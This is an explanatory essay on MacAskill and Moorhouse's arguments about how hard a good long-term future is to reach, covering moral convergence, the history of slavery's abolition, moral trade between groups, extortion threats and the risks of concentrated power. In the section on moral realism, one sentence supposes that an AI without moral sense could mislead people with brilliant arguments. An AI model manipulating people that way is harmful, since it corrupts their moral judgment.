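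This seems to favour giving every important decision to one person. If five committees each decide one question, a single mistake ruins the result, whereas a wise ruler might get everything right. Each committee would have to be right 87% of the time to match a ruler with a 50% chance of being right about everything. MacAskill calls the argument intriguing in the notes to his Forethought essay on improving the future, but says people should handle it with care because centralised power has such a terrible record.

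One danger is that a ruler who is right about one question, such as digital minds, may still be wrong about another, such as population ethics. If the ruler's five answers were independent, the expected value would again be 1/32.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a blog post, objects that the product model leaves out futures of negative value, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. Suppose that getting all five factors wrong produces a future as bad as the best one is good. The expected value is then zero for both the committees (1/32 − 1/32) and the ruler (1/2 − 1/2), so the ruler's advantage disappears. If the ruler is more likely to be foolish than wise, the committees are the better choice.

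People would also have to pick the right ruler. MacAskill warns that even well-meaning people may give in to temptation, surround themselves with flatterers, or come to want different things once they have power. They may also have deceived themselves about why they wanted it.

A society can get some of the benefit of correlation without a ruler. Suppose that half the time it reasons well and has a 90% chance of getting each factor right, and half the time it reasons badly and has a 10% chance. The overall chance of getting each factor right is still 50%, but the expected value is about 0.30, nearly ten times as high as with independent factors. Honest AI advisers and a free press could create this kind of correlation by improving many decisions at once, while leaving different people in charge of them.

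### Objections to the product model

Perhaps the factors should be added instead of multiplied. If the future's value were the average of the five factors, its expected value would be 1/2 whether or not they tended to succeed or fail together, and this argument for a single ruler would fail. Multiplication is natural for total utilitarians, since total wellbeing is the number of lives times their average quality, but it is less obvious for other goods. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a flawed future to the life of someone who has everything except freedom from chronic pain or severe depression. Such a person may be much worse off than they could have been, but few people would call their life nearly worthless.

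A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the essay, points out that no single improvement achieves much if there are very many factors. With 100 independent factors at even odds, guaranteeing one would double the expected value, but the result would still be practically zero. The commenter concludes that protecting worlds where things tend to go right for some common reason is more valuable. MacAskill replies that this is true for 100 factors but perhaps not for five, where guaranteeing one would raise the expected value from 1/32 to 1/16.

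Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a more general objection, based on Popper's argument that nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. If moral knowledge grows, any ranking of futures that we make now may be wrong. This is a good reason not to aim for one particular future. It is a weaker objection to the product model, which assumes only that there are several questions to get right, without specifying the answers.

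### Views that make good futures easy

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view *easygoing* if it rates a wide range of futures as nearly the best, and *fussy* if it does not. They intuitively much prefer their common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy and free people to a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction. But they think this intuition is mistaken, because they cannot find an easygoing view without strange consequences.

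Such a view needs a ceiling on value. Without one, twice as many flourishing galaxies are twice as good, and an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. The ceiling also has to apply to the difference humanity makes, not to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably so large that humanity could move its total value only slightly closer to a ceiling, and over such a small range value still rises in proportion to resources.

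An easygoing view also needs a plausible way to combine good and bad. Suppose it scores them separately, each with its own limit, and one happy solar system gets halfway to the limit on good. By symmetry, one miserable solar system among the 10²² stars within reach would cancel half of the maximum value, which makes the view fussy about even a trace of misery. If the view instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, it is easygoing. But if a million galaxies of happiness and misery exactly cancel out, adding one happy solar system then turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

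Another comment on the forum summary suggests avoiding this problem by multiplying people's average wellbeing by a function of population size that gradually levels off. One more happy solar system would then make almost no difference. MacAskill agrees that this works but thinks the view would probably favour human extinction. It limits how good a future can be but not how bad, so a small risk of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

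These are serious difficulties, but fussy views imply that we should take uncomfortable gambles too. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider only views on which any two futures can be ranked, so their argument does not apply to people who think that some futures cannot be compared.

Someone who is unsure which view is right could average the values that different views assign to a future. Suppose they have equal confidence in three views, one that gives the common-sense utopia almost no value and two that give it 0.8. The average is 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this method because its results depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using the method would have had to cut the weight of views without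 a ceiling on value to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd.

Even if the fussy views are right, a future that scores low on them need not be bleak. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that our world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

### What moral agreement would require

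People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) asks whether people would come to aim at what is good.

The agreement they have in mind would be widespread, accurate and motivating, meaning that most people with power would share the correct moral view and act on it. These people would also have to want whatever is best, even if it differs from what they now believe is best. Someone who would keep trying to help the poor just as before, even after learning that something else was better, does not meet this condition. If such agreement were likely, who held power would matter much less, because even a dictator would probably discover what is good and pursue it. A surprising number of people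 who read drafts of the essay believed this.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection and bargaining would lead to good values, even if humanity avoids extinction and early lock-in. People today agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will have to decide what to use them for.

People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their views could still move much further apart. Two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, but after 100 miles they could be far apart. If every step is in a random direction, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 10,000 times as much reflection would leave them 100 times further apart. The comparison fails if good arguments lead people toward the same views, and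 the dispute is largely about whether they do.

Past moral progress is weak evidence that reflection leads to good values, since people usually prefer their own values to their ancestors' whether or not values have improved. Some agreement also came from pressure rather than reflection. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. It is also unclear whether values are converging. Over 40 years, Western countries became more accepting of divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia, while acceptance in Africa and Asia stayed level or fell, according to a study by Jackson and Medvedev cited in the notes to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought.

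Great wealth could make people more altruistic. Suppose a person benefits less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, and after the first $1,000 would rather give the rest away. They would give nothing from an income of $1,000, but 99.9% of an income of $1 million. Wealth has this effect only if the desire to do good takes longest to satisfy, and some people might prefer to keep building shrines to themselves. Billionaires currently give away about 6% of what their wealth could earn, though giving is a larger share of what they spend.

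Self-interest is also unlikely to be enough. Adam Smith observed that bakers feed us because they want to earn a living, and trade has made the world much richer even though hardly anyone aimed at that. But selfish people have no reason to create happy lives that do not benefit them, and they may create miserable lives for their own benefit.

### When people disagree about facts

Some moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Superintelligent AI could settle many disputes like this, and could also point out mistakes in reasoning that people would recognise once shown.

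People would still have to want the answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and will help them carry out their plans, rather than ones who will question their basic values. They also imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner. This person might conclude after countless years of reflection that the money should go to a stranger, but would probably buy the present anyway. Better information should remove many disagreements about how to achieve shared goals, but may do little for people who have different goals or don't want to reconsider their own.

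### If there are moral facts

There is more hope of agreement if moral realism is true, because people with very different starting points, and even aliens and AI systems, could discover the same moral truths. But those truths may be strange and unwelcome. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may prefer not to learn moral truths that would require large sacrifices, just as some people dislike hearing about their duty to give to charity. If it does not, people may learn the truth and ignore it.

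People would be more likely to agree if they could recognise the value of an experience just by having it. Anyone who tried enough experiences would then learn which were best, and even selfish people would seek them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this view has some merit but does not deserve confidence. The best experiences might also require minds so unlike ours that we could not have them and remain ourselves.

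All this assumes that people would discover moral facts through reflection. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises the essay for not defending that assumption. If people instead perceive right and wrong through a kind of moral sense, an AI without that sense could mislead them with brilliant arguments.

### If values depend on the person

Subjectivists hold that what is good depends on people's attitudes. In the simplest version, an outcome is better if you now prefer it. People already want conflicting things, so no society could share all their preferences. More sophisticated subjectivists hold that what is good depends on what a person would want after ideal reflection. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to humanity as a whole.

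MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why reflection should lead everyone to the same values. Even two people who came to care only about pleasure could still disagree about which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If the best use of resources is far better than almost all others, each might regard the other's ideal future as mostly wasted. People could also disagree about how to reflect, such as how far to trust their intuitions or how much to let themselves change.

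Some readers replied that after reflection they would still want other people to get what *they* want. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a six-year-old who is sure they will always be best friends with a classmate. The comparison is a fair warning about minds that change beyond recognition, but people could decide in advance to protect this preference. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument also depends on the idea that few kinds of future count as good. A subjectivist who would be content with many kinds of happy future does not need everyone to agree on the details.

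### The abolition of slavery as a test

If reflection reliably improved people's values, slavery would probably have been abolished eventually, however history had gone. If abolition depended on a lucky combination of events, we should be less confident that moral progress will continue.

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits by showing that the Atlantic slave economy remained lucrative well into the nineteenth century. The claim about ideas has held up better, and historians still debate whether wider changes in society had made the end of slavery inevitable. Without falling profits as an explanation, moral argument becomes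 a more plausible cause of abolition, but this does not show that the argument was bound to succeed.

Brown gives a more contingent explanation in *Making Sense of Moral Change*. The American Revolution and its aftermath created the circumstances in which a group formed in the late 1780s and committed itself to ending Britain's slave trade. 80,000 Hours explains in an interview with Brown that MacAskill relied heavily on Brown's research when he argued in *What We Owe the Future* that abolition was not inevitable. *What We Owe the Past*, which discusses MacAskill's account of British abolition, calls his understanding of history "strangely naive".

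Brown's explanation is better evidence about the timing of abolition than about whether it would have happened eventually. Without the American Revolution, a similar movement might have begun fifty years later, or not at all, and we can't know which. Some later events suggest that argument alone was not enough. Many countries abolished slavery under British pressure, and Napoleon restored it in 1802 in French colonies where it had been illegal since 1794. But in 1791, the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began the revolt that freed them without British pressure.

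If values can be locked in, the timing alone could determine the outcome. Suppose a slave-owning society has a 10% chance each decade of starting a successful abolition movement. It will almost certainly start one within 500 years, but there is a 59% chance that it won't within the first 50. If its rulers locked in their values after 50 years, slavery would probably last.

Slavery may also be an unusually favourable case for moral progress, because its victims could protest, escape and rebel. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day cannot do these things, and people could design digital minds that never want to do them. In both cases, someone else would have to notice the wrong and care enough to stop it.

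### How groups that disagree could trade

A good future may not require everyone to agree. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges between people with different moral views that both sides think make the world better. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering.

Trade could achieve far more when people divide up space. Suppose traditionalists mainly want a wonderful civilisation in the Milky Way. Out of 100 points, they give 99 to controlling all of it and one to controlling all the other galaxies combined. Expansionists want as many flourishing lives as possible, so they give one point to each 1% of all galaxies. If the two groups split everything evenly, each gets 50 points. If the traditionalists take the whole Milky Way and the expansionists take the rest, the traditionalists get 99 points and the expansionists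 almost 100.

Even a small minority could do well. If the expansionists start with only 1% of everything, they have one point and the traditionalists have 99. The expansionists could then offer their 1% of the Milky Way for half of all the other galaxies. The traditionalists would gain 0.99 points and lose 0.5, so they should accept. The expansionists would end up with 51 points instead of one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this kind of trade the most likely way to reach a mostly great future if the target is narrow. It would require only some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, to hold the correct view and act on it. Superintelligent AI could help by finding good bargains and making contracts that nobody can break. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill had put the expected value of a future in which humanity survives at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in the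 essay raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and he later settled on 5–10%.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that trade matters only if some people have correct moral views, others do not, and those with correct views have significant power, which may be an unlikely combination. But a society can allow trade without knowing who is right, and if everyone eventually agrees, it will have lost little by allowing it.

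### What can spoil the bargain

Trade works badly between groups that always want more resources. If two groups each want every galaxy for a different purpose, neither can help the other without giving up galaxies it wants, and each may get only half of what it wants. They can do better if some use of the galaxies suits both. For example, a society of blissful and wise people might be worth 80% of the ideal both to those who value only bliss and to those who value mainly wisdom, so both would prefer it to an even split. But people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods may find no such compromise, even if their values look similar to an outsider.

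MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people who always want more as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, that would be one in 100 of this group. Even if everyone outside the group sold their claims to distant galaxies, altruists might therefore end up with only about 1% of them. Delay could shrink that share further, because people who would happily sell their claims today for a long and comfortable life may want the galaxies for themselves once they have such a life.

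Threats could do more damage than failed deals. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. In the notes to their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a future in which 1% of resources go to carrying out threats. If the worst uses of resources are as bad as the best uses are good, the future still has 98% of its potential value (99 − 1). If they are 100 times as bad, its value is negative (99 − 100).

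People with good values may be especially vulnerable to extortion, because they are less willing to make threats themselves. They could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Laws against blackmail might help, but existing laws do not cover every threat of this kind, and it may be hard to draw an exact line between hard bargaining and extortion. The researcher Tobias Baumann has proposed giving AI systems a "surrogate goal", something harmless that they care about protecting. Extortionists would then threaten that goal instead, and nothing of real value would be lost if they followed through.

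If people can prevent such threats, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect trade to lead to a mostly great future on every view they consider that puts a low ceiling on value. If even a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats, they expect a mostly great future only on those views that subtract bad from good before applying the ceiling and don't weigh bad things much more heavily than good ones. They therefore think we should try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices.

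Concentrated power would remove many possible trading partners. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds the correct moral view. If ten people chosen at random control the world, the chance that any of them holds it is only about 1%. If 10,000 people share control, at least one almost certainly does. Majority rule can also hinder trade, because a majority may ban things that it does not care about but a minority values highly. Many rich countries, for example, ban psychedelic drugs.

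### Dividing territory instead of decisions

Trade also weakens the argument for a single wise ruler. The five committees did badly because each controlled one factor everywhere, so one mistake could ruin the whole future. Suppose instead that each of 100 groups controls its own region and decides all five questions there. If each group, like the ruler, is equally likely to get everything right or everything wrong, the expected value is again 1/2. But about half of the regions will succeed, whereas the ruler has a 50% chance of ruining everything. The groups can also trade, and the less successful ones can copy the others.

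Dividing territory among groups is not enough if one group can harm the rest. A cruel group could fill its own territory with suffering, or threaten to do so to extort resources from its neighbours. The groups would need some common rules and somebody with enough power to enforce them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that seeking as much power as possible is usually a mistake, even for someone who expects most others to end up with bad values. Suppose nobody's values converge and you have a billionth of the world's power. The future might then have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you controlled everything. Spending your life increasing your power a hundredfold would raise that to only about a millionth. If instead many people's values would converge under good conditions, the future is worth far more, and you could probably add more than a millionth of its potential value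 by helping humanity survive or reason better. They admit that this argument does not work for anyone who is already extremely powerful, so it may fail to persuade the people most able to take over.
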